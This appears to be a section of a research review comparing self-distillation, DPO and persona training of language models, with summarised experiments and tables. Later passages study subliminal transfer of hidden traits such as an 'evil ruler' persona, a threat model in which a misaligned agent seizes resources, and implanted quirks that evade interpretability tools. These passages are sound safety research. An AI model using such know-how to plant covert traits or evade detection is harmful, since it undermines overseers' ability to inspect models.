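Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied what the teacher's extra text does to the way a model reasons. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model different amounts of help with 100 mathematics problems and counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

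| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A student trained to match a teacher that was given the solution picks up the teacher's confidence without the information that justified it. SDPO with the full solution cut the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by about 40%, while GRPO slightly raised it. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller.

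Shorter responses could also explain the drop, so Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This supports their explanation but doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length, because the penalty reduced both. The number of these words is also an unreliable measure of good reasoning. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that these words became more frequent during another form of self-distillation, and that incorrect responses contained more of them than correct ones.

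Losing these expressions matters less when the problems are repetitive. SDPO had done well on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. The small training sets also caused the largest drops in performance on new competition problems, so a model can score well in training while getting worse at new problems.

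### The student's failures as rejected responses

When the student generates the rejected response, the correction comes from the chosen response and from whatever evidence shows that the rejected one is worse. *SODA* uses a single batch of the student's responses as the rejected ones. It reports matching or beating fully on-policy methods while running ten times faster, and concludes that targeting the student's own errors matters far more than continuously sampling new ones.

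Cai and colleagues tested whether the errors need to be the student's own. They used the same two stages as *SODA* on Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each student first learned from programming solutions by GPT-4o, then went through DPO on 24,248 new problems. The chosen responses were again GPT-4o's, and every rejected response failed at least one test of the program. Only the model that wrote the failures varied. The table shows average success over four attempts at new problems:

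| Student | SFT on the chosen responses only | Failures of the original student | Failures of the fine-tuned student | Failures of the best smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 54.6% | 52.7% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 63.9% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 67.5% |

In all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller Qwen model, using the smaller model's failures as rejected responses worked better than using either version of the student's own failures. For the three smaller students, DPO on their own failures did worse than training without rejected responses. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues gradually replaced the 14B student's failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate rose from 59.73% with no failures replaced to 62.04% with half replaced and 63.28% with all replaced.

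The first part of their explanation is that a useful failure resembles an attempt at the task. When the rejected responses were gibberish of the same length, the 14B student scored 60.9%, no better than when it trained on the chosen responses alone. Using failed programs for other problems as the rejected responses gave 62.0%, and shuffling the tokens in those programs still gave 61.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from pushing the student away from a general kind of bad code rather than from correcting specific mistakes.

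Second, a useful failure is fairly unlikely under the reference model. A strong student's failure is often a near miss, so DPO also lowers the probability of the parts it got right. If a task calls for `max(xs)`, the near miss `max(0, max(xs))` contains the right operation, whereas `min(xs)` contrasts directly with `max(xs)`. Cai and colleagues tested this by choosing among several failures by the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on failures that were unlikely under the reference model led to 63.1% success, compared with 61.9% for likely ones.

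They formalise the idea by measuring how much a set of failures moves the student along the direction that most improves its performance. If $a$ is the total movement along this direction, forwards or backwards, and $c$ is the share that goes backwards, the net effect at the start of training is proportional to

$$a(1-2c).$$

Failures unrelated to the task have a small $a$, and near misses may have a large $c$. The formula helps explain the experiments, but it is not enough to select data because neither $a$ nor $c$ can be observed directly.

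The advantage of using a smaller model's failures is mostly in reliability. The 32B student solved 76.1% of problems at least once in four attempts when trained with the best smaller model's failures, and 76.0% when trained with failures from its own fine-tuned version. The pattern was less regular on mathematics, where the 72B student did worse on AIME with the 1B Llama failures than with its own. Programming and mathematics also have automatic checks for failure. Character training has no such check, and a smaller model's responses would bring differences in style that a programming test does not measure. For character training, the student's own responses may still give a cleaner contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

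### The student's responses as chosen ones

If the student also wrote the chosen response, the correction comes from the judge that chose it. Running tests on a program or checking a result against a known numerical answer adds information from outside the model. A model that judges its own responses may miss the same kinds of errors it missed when writing them.

Suppose 10% of a student's answers are correct, 18% are wrong but plausible, and 72% are obviously wrong. A judge accepts the first two kinds and rejects the third. If the student learns to write only answers that the judge accepts, 36% of its answers will be correct and 64% will be plausible errors. The student is now correct more often, but it also makes plausible errors more than three times as often. Another round with the same judge changes nothing, because the judge now accepts every answer the student writes. Random errors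 by the judge would do less harm, since a judge that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same wrong answer does not consistently reinforce it.

Preference training can also magnify a slight bias. Suppose two styles are equally good and equally common, but the judge prefers the more confident one 60% of the time. At DPO's optimum, the odds of the confident style grow by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ its share rises from 50% to 60%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 98%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but repeated rounds move the student further in the same direction. If the student is also the judge, its judgments may shift along with its outputs. DICE needed a length penalty because its implicit reward was biased toward longer responses.

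A separate judge helps only if its errors differ from the student's. Developers can check this by comparing the judge's choices with human judgments or test results, especially on responses the student scores highly. If the judge's scores keep rising from round to round while real quality stays level, the student is learning the judge's errors and another round isn't worthwhile.

### Imitating the student's own text

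SFT on self-generated text gets its correction from a filter or from the prompt that produced the text. Kim and colleagues compared the two. They fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either without help or with the solution in the prompt:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Responses written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
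| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The same model wrote both sets and every answer was correct, yet only one set was harmless. With a solution in its prompt, a model is a different policy from the one that users will meet, and its text can be far from what the unprompted student would write. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found similar damage when five models learned from their own correct solutions with expressions of doubt suppressed. The largest model fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME problems. (With only 30 problems in the test, the smallest drops amounted to two problems each.)

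The unaided responses did little harm but brought no clear benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers, sampling new ones throughout, and it did get better at science questions. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that fresh sampling was the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that keeping only a model's correct responses gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's original one in KL divergence. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, the distance is $\log(1/p)$. When only C counts as correct, $p$ is 0.01 and the distance is 4.6. Even training on perfectly filtered responses therefore moves the student a long way when the wanted behaviour is rare, and the developer has to collect about a hundred responses for each one worth keeping.

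To teach a persona, a developer may still want the student to imitate text from a copy of itself that has a constitution in its prompt. The main test is whether the student could have good reasons to write that text without seeing the constitution. It could for a more considerate tone, but not for a confident answer that depends on a fact in the prompt or a reference to "the principles above".

### Traits that the text does not show

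A dataset can look harmless and still change a student's behaviour, an effect known as subliminal learning. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a copy of a model to prefer owls, then had this teacher generate lists of seemingly random numbers. When they trained the original model on these lists, it came to prefer owls too.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general explanation and show that it also applies to ordinary preference data. They start from evidence that a model's log-probabilities have an approximately linear structure. If $s$ is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message, then

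$$\log\pi(y\mid s,x)\approx\langle\psi(s),\phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

The vector $\psi(s)$ describes the effect of the instructions, and $\phi(x,y)$ describes the prompt and response. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning mainly changes $\psi(\varnothing)$, the vector for a model without instructions. Training on any preference pair then pushes this vector in some direction. If the instruction "answer in Spanish" would slightly strengthen the preference for the chosen response, part of the push is towards answering in Spanish, even if both responses are in English.

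One pair has a negligible effect, but consistent effects add up faster than random ones. Suppose each pair pushes the student towards a trait by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 pairs, the consistent part is 2 and the random part is typically about 10. After 10,000 pairs they are 200 and about 100, and after a million pairs they are 20,000 and about 1,000.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this by selecting pairs from a public dataset according to how a system prompt shifted a teacher's preferences. After DPO on a selection with no Spanish, students answered mostly in Spanish without being told to. Other selections gave students a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The effect also occurred when teacher and student came from different model families. The researchers' theorem covers only the case where teacher and student start as the same model, and the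 linear structure is an approximation, so the theory does not predict how strong the effect will be for a given pair of models.

These effects came from deliberate selection, and an unselected dataset does not necessarily favor any trait. But a developer who ranks a student's responses by the implicit reward of a prompted teacher selects data in much the same way, and may pass on incidental effects of the prompt even if the student wrote every response. Training a model on text it wrote and selected without extra instructions is less likely to give it a new trait, though it can strengthen traits the model already has.

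To check for the problem, one can train a second student on randomly selected pairs from the same source and compare the two students on prompts unrelated to the training data. Reading individual examples is unlikely to reveal it. Using on-policy text can also reduce some unwanted transfer. Piskorz and colleagues found that students picked up less of the teacher's incidental style when they wrote the text themselves and training used reverse KL.

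### Conditions for each role

| Role of the student's text | Source of the correction | Conditions that make it safer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by a teacher | The teacher's probabilities | The student can use the correction without the teacher's extra text; the teacher is frozen or changes only occasionally; the learning rate is low; the teacher can still grade the text reliably | Forgetting, lost expressions of doubt, amplified formatting |
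| Rejected response | The chosen response and the evidence that it is better | The chosen response comes from a better source; the rejected one is a real attempt but not a near miss | Pushing down what the student got right |
| Chosen response | The judge | The judge has information the student lacks; its errors differ from the student's; people or tests check its choices | Reinforcing the judge's systematic errors |
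| Direct imitation | The filter, or the prompt that produced the text | The filter is reliable; the text makes sense without the extra prompt; the student already shows the behaviour fairly often | Copying a style that depends on missing information |

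## Experiments on installing skills and dispositions

The experiments closest to a direct comparison train similar students with each kind of loss, but all of them also change something else, usually the text the student learns from. Some install skills, such as mathematics and tool use, while others install dispositions, such as a persona or an attitude to risk, which should also appear in situations unlike the training prompts.

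### Preference pairs in place of KL matching

Yu and colleagues call their method preference-based self-distillation (PBSD). As in OPSD, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with a reference solution in its prompt. At every step, the current student writes a response $y^-$ and the teacher writes a response $y^+$. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_T(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_T(y^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

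which is the DPO loss with the teacher as the reference model. The teacher's response is always the chosen one, even when the student's is better.

Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with solutions. In a separate experiment, they used 4,046 requests that each required a correct call to a software tool. PBSD and OPSD had the same learning rate, the same 1,024-token limit on training responses and the same 500 updates. The mathematics scores are averages over three competitions:

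| Training | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Tools, 1.7B | Tools, 4B | Tools, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 36.9% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| SFT | 36.4% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 39.7% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| GRPO | 37.5% | 62.6% | 63.8% | 42.9% | 58.9% | 68.8% |
| OPSD | 43.2% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 37.2% | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| PBSD | 44.3% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 44.7% | 60.6% | 72.0% |

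PBSD's lead over OPSD in mathematics is small and depends on when training stops. The table compares the models after 500 updates, but OPSD peaked early on the 2025 AIME problems and then declined, while PBSD stayed level. A developer could avoid the decline by stopping OPSD sooner. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced OPSD, reported an average of 64.8% for the 8B model at its best checkpoints, only 0.4 points below PBSD. The 4B result is also less certain, because another table by Yu and colleagues reports an average score of 63.7% for the same default settings, which would reduce the lead from 0.5 points to 0.2.

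The lead in tool use is larger and appears at all three model sizes. But the test has only 94 examples, so the 8B model's 6.4-point lead amounts to about six more correct calls. Yu and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the uncertainty from such a small test.

PBSD also seems to preserve more of the student's way of reasoning. On 11 hard AIME problems, the untrained 4B student's responses were on average 2.4 times as long as those of the teacher, which could see the solutions. That ratio fell to 1.1 after OPSD and 1.6 after PBSD. This fits the evidence that training a student to match a teacher with access to the solutions can suppress useful doubt, although length is only a rough sign of that.

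### Whether PBSD aims beyond its teacher

Yu and colleagues derive their loss from the KL-penalised reward objective, with the teacher as the reference model. The optimum of this objective is the teacher reweighted by exponentiated reward. They prove that this optimum scores higher on the objective than the teacher does, unless the reward $r$ is the same for all the teacher's responses. The proof is correct, but the training pairs record only which model wrote each response, so they contain no information about $r$.

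If the student already equals the teacher, every log-ratio in the loss is zero, so every pair has the same weight. The chosen and rejected responses also come from the same distribution, so the updates that raise the probability of one and lower the probability of the other cancel on average. The teacher is therefore a stationary point of training.

If training can adjust the student's probabilities freely, there is no other stationary point that keeps every response possible. Such a student would have to be the DPO optimum for pairs in which it wrote the rejected responses itself:

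$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_T\Big(\frac{\pi_T}{\pi}\Big)^{1/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^{1+1/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_T^{1+1/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\pi_T.$$

This derivation is original to this report and does not come from Yu and colleagues. The result holds for any $\beta$. Training that refreshes the rejected responses could aim beyond the teacher only if the labels carried information about quality, for example from a check of the final answer.

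The experiments are consistent with this analysis. Raising $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowered the 4B model's average in mathematics by only one percentage point, from 64.1% to 63.1%. On 30 AIME problems, a majority vote over several responses was correct on 19 for the untrained student, 22 after OPSD, 25 after PBSD and all 30 for the teacher, which was given the solutions. That advantage makes the comparison unfair, but the results give no evidence of a student outperforming its teacher.

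PBSD's gains may also come from its training text, which includes the teacher's responses as well as the student's, while OPSD uses only the student's. When the student is close to the teacher, the expected PBSD update is proportional to the SFT update on fresh responses from the prompted teacher, as in the first step of DPO. The SFT baseline does not test this explanation because it used the dataset's own solutions. Fine-tuning on the prompted teacher's responses would show how much the rejected responses add.

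Yu and colleagues also argue that a prompted copy is a better source of pairs than a larger model. Near the optimum, the information from a pair is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin. This is largest at $m = 0$ and shrinks when teacher and student are far apart. In practice, the 4B student scored about the same with either teacher, averaging 63.7% with its prompted copy and 63.6% with a 14B model.

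### Personas from preference pairs

Of the character experiments, those by Maiya and colleagues show most fully what preference pairs can install. They trained 11 personas into each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The preference pairs used a general set of prompts plus new ones related to each constitution. They ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the per-token KL penalty, and a likelihood term (the SFT loss on the chosen responses) with a weight of 0.1.

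In a second stage, the DPO-trained model for each persona wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The model then underwent supervised fine-tuning on this "introspective data".

To compare the stages, Maiya and colleagues had the original, untrained model answer a question in its usual style. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model had to continue. A classifier judged which of the 11 personas the continuation matched. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

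| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO stage and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The DPO stage alone therefore installed a persona that usually persisted after an out-of-character start. No runs omitted the likelihood term or the KL penalty, so it is unclear how much each part of the stage contributed. If the likelihood term sums over tokens, as DPO does, it provides two thirds of the initial upward push on the chosen response, because its weight is 0.1 and DPO's is 0.05. If it averages over tokens, its share is tiny.

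The introspective stage clearly improved the models. A language-model judge also found the fully trained models more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. But the fully trained models had more training, including long conversations that may have helped with follow-up questions regardless of the introspective content. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary conversation in character would test whether that content mattered. The introspective stage also depended on the DPO stage, since the DPO-trained model wrote the data for it.

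Another test measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to express. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the "loving" constitution. All three had learned from GLM 4.5 Air, so they may have converged partly on that model's way of playing the character. Training mostly preserved general abilities, although Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% with each of the two benevolent personas tested.

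### Personas from token-level distillation

Maiya and colleagues did not try token-level distillation. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with DPO on fictional characters. Their teacher was a slowly updated copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a character profile of about 2,000 tokens in its prompt. By the later part of training, the student saw only a summary of about 100 tokens. The student wrote its side of long conversations, and the loss compared the two models at each token, giving more weight to reverse KL where the teacher was confident and to forward KL where it was uncertain.

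All the methods had access to the full profiles in training and only the summaries in testing:

| Training | CharacterBench (out of 5) | Persona consistency on CharacterEval (out of 5) | Character knowledge and style on SocialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.00 | 2.90 | 59.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 3.15 | 3.08 | 61.5% |
| Off-policy distillation from a 72B model | 3.27 | 3.16 | 64.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.39 | 3.47 | 65.5% |
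| OSPD | 3.51 | 3.49 | 67.6% |

OSPD beat DPO on all three benchmarks, but the comparison did not test the loss alone, because OSPD also included an SFT term, a filter that discarded out-of-character conversations, and a curriculum that gradually hid parts of the profile from the student. With any one of these removed, OSPD still scored at least 3.38 on CharacterBench, compared with 3.15 for DPO. Replacing the student's conversations with off-policy text lowered OSPD's score most, to 3.29. Xu and colleagues did not remove all the additions at once, and they ran each method only once.

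Removing the SFT term affected fluency as well as the persona. A judge's fluency rating fell from 91.7 to 72.4 out of 100, and the model produced repetitive text and unfinished sentences.

Also, much of what OSPD taught was knowledge of the character rather than personality. Before training, showing the model the full profile instead of the summary raised its knowledge score by 28.5 points out of 100, but its personality score by only 12.8. The result is therefore less informative about a constitution, which describes conduct and contains few facts to memorise.

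### Training an attitude to risk

Risk aversion allows a stricter test because a formula can specify how much of it the developer wants. The motive for the research is that a misaligned but risk-averse AI agent might prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing vast resources. The target in these experiments is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

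$$u(x)=-e^{-\alpha x},\qquad \alpha=0.01\text{ per dollar}.$$

An agent with this utility values a coin flip for \$100 at about \$38, so it prefers a sure \$40 to the flip. But it prefers a 75% chance of \$600 to a sure \$5, so a model that always avoids risk has not learned the target.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse in low-stakes gambles and tested it at astronomically high stakes. Developers cannot safely train on the highest-stakes choices, so risk aversion learned at low stakes has to carry over to them. Supervised fine-tuning produced risk aversion that partly carried over.

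*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares baselines from that work with distillation from a constitution. The teacher was a frozen copy of each model with the constitution, including the CARA formula, in its prompt. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a riskier one with a higher salary. Training used the sampled-token reverse KL for 500 updates. Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained a student on each.

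The baselines instead learned from menus of gambles with numerical probabilities:

- SFT used 1,000 worked answers that applied the CARA formula.
- Tie-training replaced 300 of these with questions in which the best options were exactly equal.
- DPO used 600 pairs, with the CARA answer as the chosen response and a risk-neutral answer as the rejected one.

The main benchmark used the same menu format at higher stakes. The table gives the share of choices that were best under CARA, averaged over three levels of stakes:

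| Training | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 18.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Distillation, average of 12 students | 48.7% | 32.2% | 77.2% | 68.6% |
| Distillation, best student | 53.7% | 39.3% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| The best student's prompted teacher | 84.6% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| SFT | 69.1% | 19.2% | 65.6% | 47.3% |
| Tie-training | 51.7% | 16.3% | 59.3% | 88.6% |
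| DPO | 47.0% | 43.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |

Distillation worked well on the Gemma models even though their students had never trained on menus. It had much less effect on the Qwen models, although their prompted teachers behaved as intended. DPO barely changed three of the four models but did better than any distilled student on Qwen3.8-27B.

The wording of the constitution also affected the results. On Gemma-4-31B, students averaged 80% when the constitution described the model's identity ("I am risk-averse") and 57% when it described procedures for particular situations. A developer comparing training methods could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the loss.

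### When the decision looks different

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the decision. They placed it inside a longer piece of work, had the model act through a tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words, or asked the model to divide a budget. The best Qwen students averaged 0.90 and 0.95 on these four tests, while the Qwen baselines scored between 0.46 and 0.57. On Gemma, the baselines matched or beat distillation.

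The Qwen result is surprising because the same students had chosen correctly only 54% and 39% of the time on menus. They also beat their own prompted teachers on the new formats, and matching a teacher would not by itself explain that. Part of the gap arose because the baselines transferred badly. Three of the four tests had two options, so scores near 0.5 are close to chance. When there was no menu, the baselines often answered in their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

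The baselines' training data may also explain why they failed on Qwen but not on Gemma. The Qwen baselines learned to calculate in the model's separate "thinking" channel, with a system prompt describing the task. The Gemma baselines' training used neither. The tests in the new formats also had no system prompt and had thinking mode off, so they were closer to the Gemma baselines' training.

Despite its high score, the best Gemma-4-31B student had learned excessive caution. It answered without calculating and was too cautious on every item of a fifth test, in which the favourable gamble was the right choice. On a separate set of menus that tested for this fault, its accuracy fell from 82.0% before training to 61.5%, while SFT and tie-training reached 96.5% and 98.5%.

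A low score can also be misleading. This student chose as a CARA agent would in only 26% of decisions about a user's money, compared with 81% for tie-training. But under its constitution, the model should apply this caution only to its own resources and follow the user's preferences when handling the user's resources. Some choices that the benchmark counts as errors may therefore be consistent with the constitution.

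### Why the comparison gives no clear winner

The methods differed in their training data as well as their loss. Distillation used open-ended questions and a teacher given a constitution that described the whole disposition, while DPO used finished calculations for one kind of question. If distillation generalises better, the reason could be its more varied prompts, the constitution or the token-level loss. If a baseline does better on menus, the reason may just be that it was trained on them.

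The amount of training differed too. Each distilled student trained on 64,000 of its own responses, or roughly 17 to 31 million tokens counting the control runs. DPO made three passes over its 600 pairs, or about 113 updates. Dhoot and colleagues also chose the best of 12 students on the menu benchmark, whereas each baseline was a single run. A cleaner test would use the same prompts for both methods, with the prompted teacher's responses as the chosen ones and the student's as the rejected ones.

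Other evidence suggests that DPO could have done better. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained models to follow several utility functions and found that CARA was hard to teach with SFT, while DPO did much better. In the later experiments, the DPO student may have learned to prefer a CARA calculation to a risk-neutral one without becoming likely to write either. The menu benchmark's instructions to think briefly and return only a label would make such a calculation even rarer.

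The distillation loss did not predict success either. The risk-averse Qwen3.8-27B students ended with an average reverse KL of about 0.012 per token on the training prompts, about half the 0.023 of the Gemma-4-31B students. Yet their choices on menus remained much further from their teachers' choices than those of the Gemma students. A low divergence on open-ended questions can leave a large difference in the few tokens that decide a gamble. The added LoRA weights also covered fewer attention layers in the Qwen models, which may have limited what those students could learn.

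Control runs show that the constitution's content mattered. A risk-seeking constitution lowered the share of CARA choices on Qwen3.5-9B from 44% to 29%, so this model could learn an attitude to risk through distillation. A constitution about the keeper of a small-town mineral museum raised the share on Gemma-4-12B from 10% to 22%. This suggests that distilling any persona on these prompts causes some change, but 22% is far below the 77% average with the risk-averse constitutions.

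Training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards, which the constitutions did not target. General knowledge hardly changed, with average scores on a version of MMLU staying within 1.5 points of the original models'.

### Equal behaviour, different internals

All these comparisons measure how often a model shows the intended behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) held that rate roughly constant and asked what else depends on the training method. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a particular quirk, often to test tools for examining a model's internal workings.

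The researchers trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models' quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods, spanning DPO, fine-tuning on example conversations and fine-tuning on documents that implied the quirk. One version of DPO built the quirk into the original preference-training data instead of adding it afterwards.

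Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data, which brought nearly all the methods to within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO model's quirk rate. The quirk appeared in only 0.14% of unrelated responses on average. Different methods can therefore produce a simple behaviour at similar rates with enough tuning. This weakens comparisons that ran each method at a single setting, such as the one on risk aversion.

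Models with matched behaviour still differed internally. The researchers used four techniques to look for the quirks, including one in which a second language model interprets the first model's internal activity. How easily a technique revealed a quirk varied greatly with the training method, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk and the base model. Integrated DPO often made quirks harder to detect than training added afterwards did.

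Students trained on another model organism's responses usually had quirks that were even harder to detect. These students came from a different base model and were fine-tuned on finished conversations without the teacher's token probabilities, so the experiment does not show how token-level distillation affects detection. It also did not test whether the quirks would survive further training, so quirks that are harder to detect may not be more deeply installed.
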